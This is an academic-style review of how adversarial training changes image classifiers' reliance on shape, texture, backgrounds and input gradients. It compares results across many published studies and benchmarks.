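Training with an l∞ budget of 1/255 gives the best result on stylised images in the l∞ series, 22.1%, but a robust accuracy of only 1.7%. A budget of 8/255 raises robust accuracy to 31.2% but lowers the stylised result to 19.8%. The attack used to measure robust accuracy is eight times larger than the 1/255 budget, so the network trained with that budget is not defenceless against smaller attacks. Even so, the whole gain on stylised images comes with the smallest budget. Results on Tiny ImageNet are similar. The smallest budget gives 18.3% on stylised images with almost no robust accuracy, and the largest gives 18.8% with a robust accuracy of 14.3%.

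The scoring method slightly favours the strongly trained networks, because it scores each network only on the images that network classified correctly before they were altered. The network with a budget of 8/255, the most robust of the three, still recognises 19.8% of its smaller set of photographs after they are stylised. That is 13.1% of all test images, slightly below the standard network's 14.0%. The network with a budget of 1/255 recognises 17.5% of all test images. When scored on all test images, adversarially trained networks still have a large advantage on Tiny ImageNet (10.2% against 5.2%) and on saturated Caltech-256 images (34.5% against 16.7%).

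With saturation, by contrast, the share of images kept climbs steadily with the budget, from 34.8% to 51.9%. Zhang and Zhu conclude that robustness goes along with the ability to capture shapes and contours. Their results on saturated and shuffled images fit that conclusion, but their results on stylised images do not. Saturation keeps the broad pattern of light and dark, while stylising paints new texture over the image, so a network has to ignore the new texture as well as do without the old.

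Zhang and Zhu found an even larger gap when they removed fine detail altogether. On Caltech-256 images filtered to keep only low spatial frequencies, the standard network still classified 15.8% correctly and an l∞-trained one 71.1%. On images with only high frequencies, the standard network did better, at 16.5% against 3.6%. Low frequencies carry an object's broad form, but also large patches of colour and the layout of the scene, so this is evidence about coarse information in general, not only shape.

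### The same tests on ImageNet

Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on their three matched pairs. For each architecture, they kept only the ImageNet validation images that both copies labelled correctly. This left 17,693 images for AlexNet, 20,238 for GoogLeNet and 27,343 for ResNet-50. Both copies therefore start at 100% accuracy on the same images. The images differ between architectures, so only comparisons within a row below are strict.

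Their scores for scrambled images are averages over the same three grids that Zhang and Zhu used. The team made the black-and-white images by using software to reduce each photograph to two tones, and the silhouettes by using a segmentation network to mark out the object. They used photographs from 16 broad categories for this test and counted an answer as correct if the network's top label belonged to the right category. The table gives the score for the standard copy first and the adversarially trained copy second.

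| Network | Scrambled, % correct | Stylised, % correct | Black-and-white, % correct | Silhouettes, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 34.6 → 16.9 | 6.3 → 9.1 | 20.1 → 35.3 | 7.7 → 9.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 49.7 → 31.2 | 13.7 → 12.5 | 43.5 → 44.6 | 10.2 → 24.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 58.0 → 34.5 | 10.7 → 15.6 | 17.0 → 53.9 | 4.0 → 22.3 |

ResNet-50's results match the prediction on all four tests. Adversarial training lowers its accuracy on scrambled images from 58.0% to 34.5%, and raises its accuracy on black-and-white images from 17.0% to 53.9% and on silhouettes from 4.0% to 22.3%.

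The gains were less consistent for the other two architectures. The paper says adversarially trained networks did "consistently" better on all three kinds of image without texture, but GoogLeNet got slightly worse on stylised images and gained only about a point on black-and-white ones. AlexNet gained less than two points on silhouettes. Only four of the nine comparisons show a gain of more than ten points. GoogLeNet's cue-conflict score rose by about 40 points, as much as AlexNet's, so a large rise in that score does not guarantee better recognition of stylised images.

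Scrambling lowered accuracy by 18 to 24 points in all three pairs. This test had no underfitted control. Using only images that both copies classify correctly partly makes up for this, but the adversarially trained copy is still the weaker classifier. On Caltech-256, being weaker was enough to account for more than half of a similar drop.

Contrast may also affect these results. The large gains appear on black-and-white images, silhouettes and heavily saturated images, which all have very high contrast. Adversarially trained networks do badly when contrast is low. Chen and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, and adversarial training lowered its accuracy from 64.5% to 3.7% on foggy images and from 61.5% to 3.4% on images with reduced contrast. Both alterations leave the outline in place. A network that learns to ignore small differences in brightness might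 well fail when all the differences become small, and benefit when they become large, whatever cues it uses.

Contrast is probably not the whole explanation. When Zhang and Zhu lowered the saturation level, which pushes all values towards grey, performance fell about equally for their standard and adversarially trained networks.

### Line drawings and silhouettes

Zhang and Zhu describe adversarially trained networks as biased towards "shapes and edges". Networks that recognise objects by their edges should do well on drawings made only of edges. Gavrikov and colleagues report accuracy on edge drawings, silhouettes, sketches and stylised images from 16 categories, for the networks whose shape accuracy they measured. The figures below are for an l∞ budget of 4/255.

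| Network | Edge drawings, % correct | Silhouettes, % correct | Sketches, % correct | Stylised, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 18.1 → 26.9 | 41.9 → 56.9 | 59.0 → 50.9 | 36.0 → 40.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8 → 25.6 | 48.1 → 58.8 | 61.3 → 60.5 | 34.4 → 43.3 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 28.8 → 30.6 | 56.9 → 63.8 | 64.1 → 61.9 | 36.5 → 46.6 |
| XCiT-S12 | 37.5 → 31.9 | 61.9 → 63.8 | 71.1 → 70.8 | 57.8 → 48.8 |
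| People | 87.1 | 75.3 | 91.6 | 47.1 |

Adversarial training raises ResNet-50's accuracy on edge drawings only from 23.8% to 25.6%, which is three more images out of 160. People score 87.1%. ResNet-18 starts lower and improves more, while the transformer gets worse. None of the four models improves on sketches.

With adversarial training, however, all four networks classify silhouettes more accurately. The ResNets gain 7 to 15 points, and the largest adversarially trained transformer, XCiT-L12, reaches 69.4%, only 6 points below people. These accuracies are much higher than those of Chen and colleagues, who used silhouettes from a segmentation network without manually selecting them. Their test also compared all 1,000 ImageNet classes, whereas the usual procedure for the 16-category images compares only the 16 categories.

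Adversarial training helps classifiers recognize silhouettes but hardly helps with edge drawings, even though both can show the same outline. A silhouette shows the outline as the border of a large dark area, while an edge drawing shows it as thin lines with blank space on both sides. Gavrikov and colleagues point out that the edge drawings differ strongly from photographs at high spatial frequencies, and argue that adversarial training tends to hurt performance on images whose frequencies differ from those of the training photographs.

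"Relying on edges" can therefore mean two things. The first is sensitivity to contours within a photograph, where changing pixels along the object's border affects the output more than changing pixels elsewhere. Zhang and Zhu's saliency maps suggest that adversarially trained networks have this property. The second is recognising objects from contours alone, which edge drawings test, and there adversarial training brings little or no improvement. A network can have the first property without the second because a contour in a photograph is the border between two areas of different brightness or colour. The network may respond strongly to the border's position and still need the areas themselves to recognise the object.

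In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested 50 people and more than 1,000 networks on everyday objects in 12 categories, shown as photographs, complete contours and contours broken into fragments. Most networks did well on the complete contours. But with 35% of the fragments left, people were right half the time, while most networks were barely above chance, even after the team had trained a new final layer on fragmented images.

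Differences between the tests may explain why networks did well on complete contours while ResNet-50 scored 24% on edge drawings. The tests used different drawings, objects and numbers of categories, and many of the networks tested on contours had that extra training on similar images. A network's internal features can contain enough information to recognise a contour drawing even if its original output layer makes little use of that information.

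Lonnqvist and colleagues also measured how much better a network does when the fragments are short line segments that follow the contour instead of dots. This advantage indicates how well the network joins fragments into a line. A network trained on Stylized-ImageNet showed barely half the human advantage, despite its high cue-conflict score. The study is about training data and network size, not adversarial training, but it shows that a network can often choose the shape label without joining contours as people do.

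### Objects and backgrounds

Most of the altered images above keep the background. A stylised or black-and-white photograph of a ship still has a horizon, and shuffling scatters the horizon along with the ship. A classifier could therefore do better on such images by using the layout of the scene instead of the shape of the object.

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, tested which region matters by adding noise to only one of them. They collected outlines of the main object in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs from ten broad classes, such as bird, ship and truck. Each network kept its trained weights and got a new final layer for the ten classes. The team then measured its accuracy with noise on the object, a_fg, and with noise on the background, a_bg, and combined the two into a score called relative foreground sensitivity:

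$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{a_{fg}+a_{bg}}{2}$$

A network that is right 80% of the time with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object has a mean accuracy of 70% and a score of 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. The score divides the gap between the two accuracies by the largest gap possible at that mean, so that networks with different overall resistance to noise can be compared. A higher score means the object matters more relative to the background.

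Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest scores of any group, well below standard ResNets, and the training budget made little difference. They also lost a lot of accuracy when the team painted the background grey. Heat maps of the regions that most influenced the output overlapped with the object about equally for all kinds of network, so the maps would not have revealed the difference.

In a follow-up, *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) tested twenty adversarially trained ResNets, ten with l2 budgets and ten with l∞ budgets. One test pastes an object onto the background of another photograph, from either the same category or a random one. With random backgrounds, a standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of the accuracy it had with same-category backgrounds, while a ResNet-50 trained with an l2 budget of 5 lost 18.9%.

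The effect depends on the norm used in training. Nine of the ten l2-trained networks had a larger absolute gap between matching and random backgrounds than their standard counterparts, but only five of the ten l∞-trained networks did. On a second test, with land birds and water birds pasted onto the wrong habitat, the counts were ten of ten and six of ten. Some l∞-trained copies of a wider ResNet depended on the background less than the standard copy.

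The team's explanation for the difference uses a linear model, which predicts a number Y from features X with weights θ. The worst that an attacker with budget ε can do to its squared error is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}\left(Y - \langle X+\delta, \theta\rangle\right)^2 = \left(|Y - \langle X,\theta\rangle| + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\right)^2, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p}+\tfrac{1}{q}=1$$

Adversarial training penalises the size of the weights, measured in the norm q that pairs with the attacker's norm p. Suppose one feature describes the object and another describes the background, and the two nearly always agree. A weight of 1 on the object alone has an l2 norm of 1. Weights of ½ on each feature make almost the same prediction with an l2 norm of 0.71, so an l2 attacker can do less damage. Against an l∞ attacker, the relevant norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases,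 so using the background does not help unless its feature varies on a larger scale. Object and background features are separate in this model, and it does not account for the reduced dependence on the background in some l∞-trained networks.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 supports the idea that a cue outside the object can help against attacks. Researchers tinted half of the classes slightly red and the other half slightly green, with some exceptions, and trained networks normally. The more reliably the tint indicated the class, the more accurate the network was under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints.

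Adversarially trained networks therefore use information from both the object and its background. The object still matters most, since even the l2-trained ResNet-50 kept about four fifths of its accuracy on random backgrounds. But l2 training in particular makes the background matter more than in a standard network. This fits the earlier finding that an adversarially trained network groups images mainly by the surrounding scene. Of the altered images here, only silhouettes remove both the texture and the scene while keeping the object's area, so the gains on them are the best evidence in this group that adversarial training improves recognition by the object's own shape.

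## Whether a higher score means more use of shape

Adversarial training raises the shape bias score far more than it improves recognition of silhouettes or edge drawings, possibly because the score measures how often a network's answer matches shape rather than texture on one particular set of images, not how well the network uses shape. That frequency can change for several reasons.

### How the ratio can rise

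Suppose a standard network gives 150 shape answers and 450 texture answers on the 1,200 cue-conflict images. Two kinds of retraining, A and B, then both double its score:

| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias score, % | Shape accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 150 | 450 | 600 | 25 | 12.5 |
| After training A | 150 | 150 | 900 | 50 | 12.5 |
| After training B | 450 | 450 | 300 | 50 | 37.5 |

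Training A and Training B gave the network the same shape bias score. Training A only made the network worse at naming textures, while Training B tripled the number of shapes it names without changing its texture answers.

Shape accuracy distinguishes A from B, but it doesn't measure shape use alone either, because the network's answer depends on both shape and texture. For example, a network shown a cat with elephant skin might output 3 for "cat" and 5 for "elephant". If retraining lowers the elephant output to 2 and leaves the cat output at 3, the answer changes to "cat" and shape accuracy goes up, even though the cat's shape contributes as much as before.

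The score also depends on the images. If the texture fills more of each image than the shape does, or is easier to recognise, every network will look more biased towards texture.

### One network, scores from 21% to 89%

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, used the standard PyTorch ResNet-50 throughout and edited the images. Style transfer applies the texture to the whole image, including the background, while the shape takes up only part of it. They replaced the background of the original cue-conflict images with white, and then shrank the object. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two.

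| Images | Shape bias score, % | Given either label, % | Given the shape label, % | Given the texture label, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4 | 65.8 | 14 | 52 |
| Landscape behind the object | 55.2 | 58.8 | 32 | 26 |
| White background | 66.3 | 66.3 | 44 | 22 |
| White background, object at 50% size | 87.7 | 57.1 | 50 | 7 |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89.1 | 42.7 | 38 | 5 |

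With a white background, the standard network gives the shape label to 44% of the images. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 reaches the same share on the original images. The standard network can therefore already recognise about that many of these shapes when the background is clean, and adversarial training need not have taught it any new ones. (The white background also makes the outline stand out more, so less competition from texture is probably not the whole reason.)

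The ratio is misleading in the last row. When the object shrinks from half to a quarter of its size, the network gives fewer shape answers (38% instead of 50%), but the score rises because texture answers fall even faster.

Wolff and Wolff attribute the effect of size to geometry, because halving an object's width halves the length of its outline but reduces its textured area to a quarter. They found the same dependence on area in artificial images. They trained ResNet-18 networks on pictures that each contained two features from a set of coloured circles, simple shapes and patterns, then tested them on pairs of features associated with different classes. The networks tended to classify by whichever feature covered more pixels. When the researchers swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preference reversed.

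Standard and adversarially trained networks still differ, since both were tested on the same images. But a score of 22% or 70% describes how a network responds to one particular mixture of cues, which contains a lot of texture.

### The images that the score leaves out

Because the score ignores images that get neither label, and each network fails on different ones, two scores rest on different sets of pictures.

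Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, avoided this by using a procedure from research on children. Each trial has three images: an anchor, one image that shares only its shape, and one that shares only its texture. They ran all three through the network and checked which of the two matches had features more similar to the anchor's at the second-last layer. Every trial produces an answer, so none is excluded.

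On the original cue-conflict images, a standard ResNet-50 chose the shape match in only 2% of trials, compared with a score of about 20% under the usual procedure. Counting every trial, including the images the usual procedure discards, made the network look even more dependent on texture. But the new procedure also compares internal features instead of labels, so the discarded images may not explain the whole difference.

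As the researchers faded the background to white, every network chose shape more often. By the end, the transformers chose it 70% to 80% of the time, and the standard ResNet-50 just over 50%. But this procedure is flawed too. An untrained ResNet-50 with random weights also favored shape quite strongly, possibly because the anchor and its shape match covered the same pixels. With unfamiliar shapes and patterns at random positions, the untrained network fell to about chance.

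Tartaglini and colleagues tested no adversarially trained networks, so the size of the rise on a test that keeps every trial is unknown.

### REFINED-BIAS: one cue per image

Kim and colleagues replaced both the images and the score. They argue, in part, that many cue-conflict images are hard to read. People asked to name both cues got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. Convolutional networks choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, on average. Restricting the choice to the benchmark's categories raised these figures to 20% and 30%, so many of the answers counted in a shape bias score are not the network's top prediction among all 1,000 classes.

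Their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, has 20 categories. Ten are easy to tell by shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten by texture, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral. Each category has 300 images, and each image contains only one cue:

- For a shape image, software cuts out the object, blurs its interior to remove texture, and draws the remaining contours in white on black.
- For a texture image, software crops patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from its edges, and rearranges them.

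People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

Kim and colleagues then measure how high the correct label comes in the network's ranking of all its labels:

$$\text{shape sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here N is the number of shape images and r_i is the rank of the correct label for image i. A correct label ranked first counts as 1, one ranked second as 1/2 and one ranked hundredth as 1/100. Texture sensitivity is the same average over the texture images. Because shape and texture cues never appear together, weaker recognition of texture cannot raise shape sensitivity.

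### Sensitivity after adversarial training

The twelve adversarially trained ResNet-50s come from the same public collection as those in the earlier comparisons. The table also includes a network trained on both stylised and ordinary pictures.

| Training | Cue-conflict shape bias score, % | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| l2, 0.05 | 27 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
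| l2, 0.1 | 32 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| l2, 0.25 | 38 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| l2, 0.5 | 43 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| l2, 1 | 53 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| l2, 3 | 69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| l2, 5 | 74 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| l∞, 0.5/255 | 41 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| l∞, 1/255 | 50 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| l∞, 2/255 | 58 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| l∞, 4/255 | 64 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| l∞, 8/255 | 74 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Stylised and ordinary pictures | 37 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

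Shape sensitivity does not rise with the budget, unlike the cue-conflict score. It averages 0.54 over the twelve networks, slightly below the standard network, and is clearly higher only at the smallest budget in each norm. On the older test, adversarial training at an l2 budget of 3 produces a far larger gain than training on stylised pictures (69% against 37%). On the new test, training on stylised pictures scores higher (0.73 against 0.50).

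The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. One ResNet-50, trained with a modern recipe that blends pairs of photographs, scores only 20% on the cue-conflict images, but its sensitivity is 0.85 for shape and 0.68 for texture. It therefore recognises both cues better than the standard network does. The cue-conflict score cannot show this because it is a ratio.

These results do not prove that adversarial training leaves the use of shape unchanged. First, the shape images are white outlines on a black background, and a benchmark of this kind would probably miss the improvement that adversarially trained networks show on silhouettes.

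General accuracy matters as well. At an l2 budget of 3, the adversarially trained network is about 17% less accurate on ordinary photographs than the standard network, in relative terms, and about 12% less sensitive to each cue. If performance on outlines falls slightly less than overall accuracy, the network may depend on outlines a little more than before.

The measure also looks noisy. Shape sensitivity drops from 0.67 to 0.51 between l2 budgets of 0.05 and 0.1, although the two networks were trained almost identically and their cue-conflict scores are five points apart. Kim and colleagues give narrow confidence intervals, but with one network per budget, the intervals don't show how much the result would change if training were repeated. A modest effect in either direction could easily go unnoticed.

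Finally, Kim and colleagues' argument is partly circular. They assumed beforehand that adversarial training should affect neither cue, and they treat finding no significant shift as a sign that their benchmark works. When they repeated the comparison on less distinctive categories, the adversarially trained networks' preference did differ significantly from the standard network's (p = 0.006).

The benchmark shows that the cue-conflict score can rise by 50 points without any improvement in recognising objects from their contours.

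### Removing shape, texture or colour

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* also compares people and networks when one cue at a time is weakened or removed. The researchers showed 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories to 20 people and twelve networks. They shuffled patches of the images to disrupt shape, smoothed surfaces to reduce texture, and converted images to grey to remove colour. They measured reliance on a cue as the share of accuracy lost when that cue was weakened or removed.

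A standard ResNet-50 kept 92% of its accuracy without colour, 80% with texture smoothed, and only 28% on images shuffled in a 6 by 6 grid. People kept almost 100%, 98% and 76% respectively. On this evidence, standard networks depend mostly on local shape, meaning parts and short stretches of contour. A modern training recipe raised ResNet-50's result on the shuffled images to 62%, so this dependence does not come from the architecture alone.

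These percentages are hard to compare across cues, because a network could lose more accuracy under shuffling if shuffling destroys more information than the filter does. The seams between shuffled tiles also lower accuracy by themselves. When the researchers drew the seams of an 8 by 8 shuffle onto unshuffled images, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 54%, compared with 7% under full shuffling.

None of the twelve networks was adversarially trained, but the study still matters for interpreting the scores of networks that were. If a standard network already depends heavily on local shape, a low cue-conflict score doesn't mean that it ignores shape, and a higher score after adversarial training need not mean that it has started to use shape. Kim and colleagues applied this suppression measure to their own adversarially trained networks and found a significant difference from the standard network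 (p = 0.000002), so conclusions about adversarial training depend on which test is used.

### The arrangement of the parts

Tests with outlines, patches and silhouettes do not show whether a network uses the overall arrangement of an object, which is what people usually mean by global shape. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) built a test for this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. An image generator produces 16 square patches that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another, so the two pictures differ only in how the patches are arranged. A network gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed on about one pair in 81.

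BagNets, which use only small patches of an image, got at most 5.5% of the pairs right, so features at the seams between patches are not enough to do well on this test. A standard ResNet-50 got 16.7%. Two transformers with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy got 23.6% and 77.8%, and the better one was trained on images paired with text.

For adversarially trained networks, the shape bias score rose with the perturbation budget while the anagram score stayed flat. Training on stylised images had much the same result. There may still have been a small relative gain on the anagram test, because networks trained with larger budgets are weaker classifiers and the test requires two correct answers. The generated pictures, painted in black on grey, are also unlike the training photographs. But a large improvement in the use of arrangement should have raised the anagram score, since other networks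 in the comparison score several times higher than ResNet-50 on the same pictures.

An earlier test gave a similar result for shape-trained networks. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, put each photograph next to two synthetic versions with the same local texture but a scrambled layout. The task is to pick the odd one out, and a network's choice is the image whose features differ most from the others'. People were right 85.5% of the time, a standard ResNet-50 69.4%, and a ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images 52.6%, even though the stylised-image network has a far higher cue-conflict score than the standard one. In maps of the pixels that most affect such networks, those pixels are often concentrated on a small feature that survives a change of style, such as an owl's eye. This may explain the result, since a network can ignore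 texture and still rely on small details.

### Less fine texture or more global shape

Adversarial training raises shape accuracy as well as the ratio, which supports the usual reading by ruling out the pattern of training A above. It doesn't rule out competition between cues, because a standard network gives just as many shape answers once the background texture is removed.

Tests without a competing texture are better evidence. Adversarially trained ResNets recognise more silhouettes, which a weaker response to texture cannot easily explain, and in most comparisons they do better on black-and-white images. Heinert and colleagues also give some support to the cue-conflict score itself. They made two versions of each photograph, one smoothed to keep its main edges and one containing only shuffled pieces of its texture, and calculated a score from a network's accuracy on each version. This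 score correlated strongly with the cue-conflict score across 43 classifiers. ConvNeXt-L, which scored higher than ResNet-101, recognised 84% of the smoothed images, compared with 33% for ResNet-101, while both recognised most of the texture images (97% and 85%). However, the anagram and REFINED-BIAS results show that better recognition of shape cannot safely be inferred from a higher score after adversarial training.

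The evidence suggests that adversarially trained classifiers are better at recognizing coarse form, such as a large dark area with the right outline, but not that they are better at using contours alone or the arrangement of parts. The claim that they make "more use of global shape" is therefore too broad.

The evidence that adversarially trained networks use fine texture less is stronger than the evidence that they use shape more. Adversarial training cuts texture answers on the cue-conflict images by about half, and on photographs filtered to keep only fine detail, an adversarially trained network does much worse than a standard one. However, texture sensitivity on REFINED-BIAS falls only from 0.57 to about 0.50, even at the largest perturbation budgets. Adversarially trained networks can still recognise a strawberry or a cheetah from patches of its surface, but they give that surface less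 weight when the image also contains other cues.

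## What input gradients look like after adversarial training

Besides testing which label a network gives an altered image, researchers can compute an input gradient to see which pixels the label is sensitive to. In standard networks these gradients look like noise, while in adversarially trained ones they trace the edges of objects. Several researchers have taken this as a sign that adversarially trained networks use features that people also use.

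### Computing and displaying a gradient

If S_c(x) is the network's score for class c on image x, the input gradient is

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

The input gradient of a class score contains one number for each pixel value. If the number for some value is 2, raising that value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. One forward and one backward pass through the network produce all the numbers. PGD does the same calculation at every step, but with the loss instead of the score. Some of the studies below also use the gradient of the loss.

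*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes several choices involved in turning these numbers into a picture. Most people show absolute values, because the sign depends on the surroundings. For example, brightening a ball makes it stand out against a dark background but not against a bright one. They also cap the largest values, since a few extreme pixels would otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. Some methods multiply the gradient by the image, which gives sharper pictures, but an edge in the result may then come from the image rather than the gradient.

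Rescaling each map to the same brightness range also hides the gradient's overall size. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) added up the absolute values of the loss gradient for two copies of Swin-B, a medium-sized transformer. The sum averaged 3,892 for the standard copy, about 100 times the average of 37 for the adversarially trained one.

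SmoothGrad is a way of removing noise from the map. Smilkov and colleagues noticed that the gradient fluctuates over distances too small to see. When they moved an image slightly in a random direction, the derivatives for a single pixel changed a lot, although the picture looked the same and the network kept labelling it correctly. They therefore averaged the gradient over n copies of the image, each with different random noise g_i of standard deviation σ:

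$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + g_i), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Adding noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. The added noise pushes some pixel values outside their valid range, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise remaining in the maps to this.

SmoothGrad makes the object easier to see even in the gradient maps of a standard network, so a noisy raw gradient is weak evidence that a network ignores the object. The gradient may be noisy only because the score fluctuates sharply with small changes to the image.

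### Edges in the gradients of robust networks

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, were the first to report that input gradients look different after adversarial training. They displayed loss gradients for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. For the photographs, they clipped each gradient to within three standard deviations of its mean and rescaled it, but did not smooth it or multiply it by the image. The gradients of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people would pick out, while those of standard networks had no visible pattern. Tsipras and colleagues called these experiments exploratory. Ross and Doshi-Velez had already seen something similar in digit and character recognition networks trained to have small input gradients.

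Zhang and Zhu used SmoothGrad, with 100 copies and 10% noise, to make maps for the networks they also tested on altered images. They took the logarithm of the class probability as the score. The adversarially trained networks had sparse maps concentrated on the object's contours for ordinary photographs, photographs saturated almost to black and white, and stylised photographs. The standard network's maps were noisy even on the saturated images, which had little texture left.

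A network trained against an attacker that shifts pixels instead of changing their values was about as vulnerable to PGD as a standard network. By the study's measure of distance between maps, its maps were also close to the standard network's and far from the PGD-trained network's. Adversarial training thus does not always produce clean maps, and the type of attack used in training matters.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured how closely input gradients resemble the edges in an image. They computed edge strength at each pixel with Sobel filters, which respond to local changes in brightness, and correlated its logarithm with the logarithm of the gradient's size over 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The correlation was −0.45 for the standard Swin-B and +0.56 for the adversarially trained one. The standard network's gradient therefore has some structure. It tends to be larger in flat regions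 than on edges, so small changes to a plain stretch of sky or wall can have a large effect on the output.

### Following the gradient to another class

A gradient map shows where a network is sensitive. To see what kind of change it is sensitive to, researchers take many steps along the gradient and look at the resulting image. Tsipras and colleagues did this by running PGD with perturbation budgets far larger than those used in training. The images still looked like noisy copies of the originals for standard networks, but often looked like members of another class for adversarially trained ones.

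Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this to generate pictures. They chose a class y and looked for the image near a starting point x₀ with the lowest loss for that class:

$$x = \underset{\|x' - x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L(x', y)$$

The network was an ordinary ResNet-50, adversarially trained on ImageNet with an l2 budget of 3, and its accuracy was only 45%. Each starting point was a blurry random image drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the chosen class's training images. The image was then changed in 60 steps of length 1, staying within a distance of 40 from the starting point, about 13 times the training budget. Spread evenly, a change of 40 would change every pixel value by about 26/255. The results are recognisable pictures of the class, but some of their colour and layout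 comes from the starting image, whose distribution already reflects the class's average appearance.

The same method filled in missing patches, sharpened low-resolution images and turned hand-drawn sketches of animals into realistic-looking pictures. The team also used it to change one kind of object into another, by training separate classifiers on pairs such as horses and zebras and then following the gradient from one class towards the other.

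These pictures are also evidence against gradient masking, in which a network resists attack only because its gradients are useless to the attacker. Following useless gradients should not produce a convincing picture of a dog. Tsipras and colleagues make this argument for adversarial training, and it is consistent with what Athalye and colleagues found when they attacked adversarially trained networks directly.

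### Randomized smoothing and other routes

Aligned gradients could be a side effect of training on PGD's perturbations, or they could be common to robust classifiers in general. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomized smoothing, a defence that needs no adversarial examples. It starts with an ordinary network f, usually trained on noisy images, and averages its output over many noisy copies of the input:

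$$\hat{f}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x+g)\right]$$

The averaged output cannot change abruptly, because nearby images have almost the same noisy copies. If one class has a clear lead, one can prove that no change within a certain l2 distance will alter the label. In practice the average can only be estimated from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Adversarial training gives no such guarantee for large networks.

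Kaur and colleagues smoothed a ResNet-50 with noise of σ = 0.5, half the range from black to white, and changed images along the gradient of a target class, up to an l2 distance of 40. The images came to resemble the target class, much as they did with an adversarially trained network, while those changed using a standard network became grainy.

Each step used the gradient of the class score averaged over 20 noisy copies of the image. This is the SmoothGrad formula with stronger noise, so part of the clean appearance must come from the averaging. Training on noise probably contributes too, since Smilkov and colleagues found that it sharpens gradient maps even without smoothing at test time. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, but it does show that a classifier can be robust and have aligned gradients without training on adversarial examples.

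Another method is to penalise the size of the gradient directly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B on unaltered photographs with an extra loss term proportional to the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Under AutoAttack at an l∞ budget of 4/255, it classified 51.6% of images correctly, compared with 56.2% for the adversarially trained copy. Both models' gradients had a correlation of +0.56 with edges. The penalty did not work on a ResNet-50 with the usual activation function, which has a kink at zero. That network classified 6.8% of images correctly under attack, compared with 30.0% for a version with a smooth activation function.

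### Measures of perceptual alignment

Most claims about aligned gradients are based on looking at images. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, say that no quantitative measure of alignment exists, and that there are countless equally good ways to make an image look more like a given class. They therefore run a large targeted attack and judge whether the changes look like features of the target class. Santurkar and colleagues showed randomly selected examples to reduce the risk of presenting only flattering ones. Even so, people can use these visual judgements to tell a standard network from a robust one, but can hardly use them to rank two robust networks.

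Scores for generated images are more objective but can mislead. The Inception Score is high when a standard classifier labels each image confidently and the images cover many classes. On ImageNet, Santurkar and colleagues' images scored 259, ahead of 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the features of generated and real images, and lower is better. Their images scored 36.0 on it, far worse than BigGAN's 7.4. The team explains that their images are in effect adversarial examples, which tend to fool other networks into confident answers as well. A high Inception Score can therefore reflect the scoring classifier's vulnerability to adversarial examples, which robust training is meant to remove.

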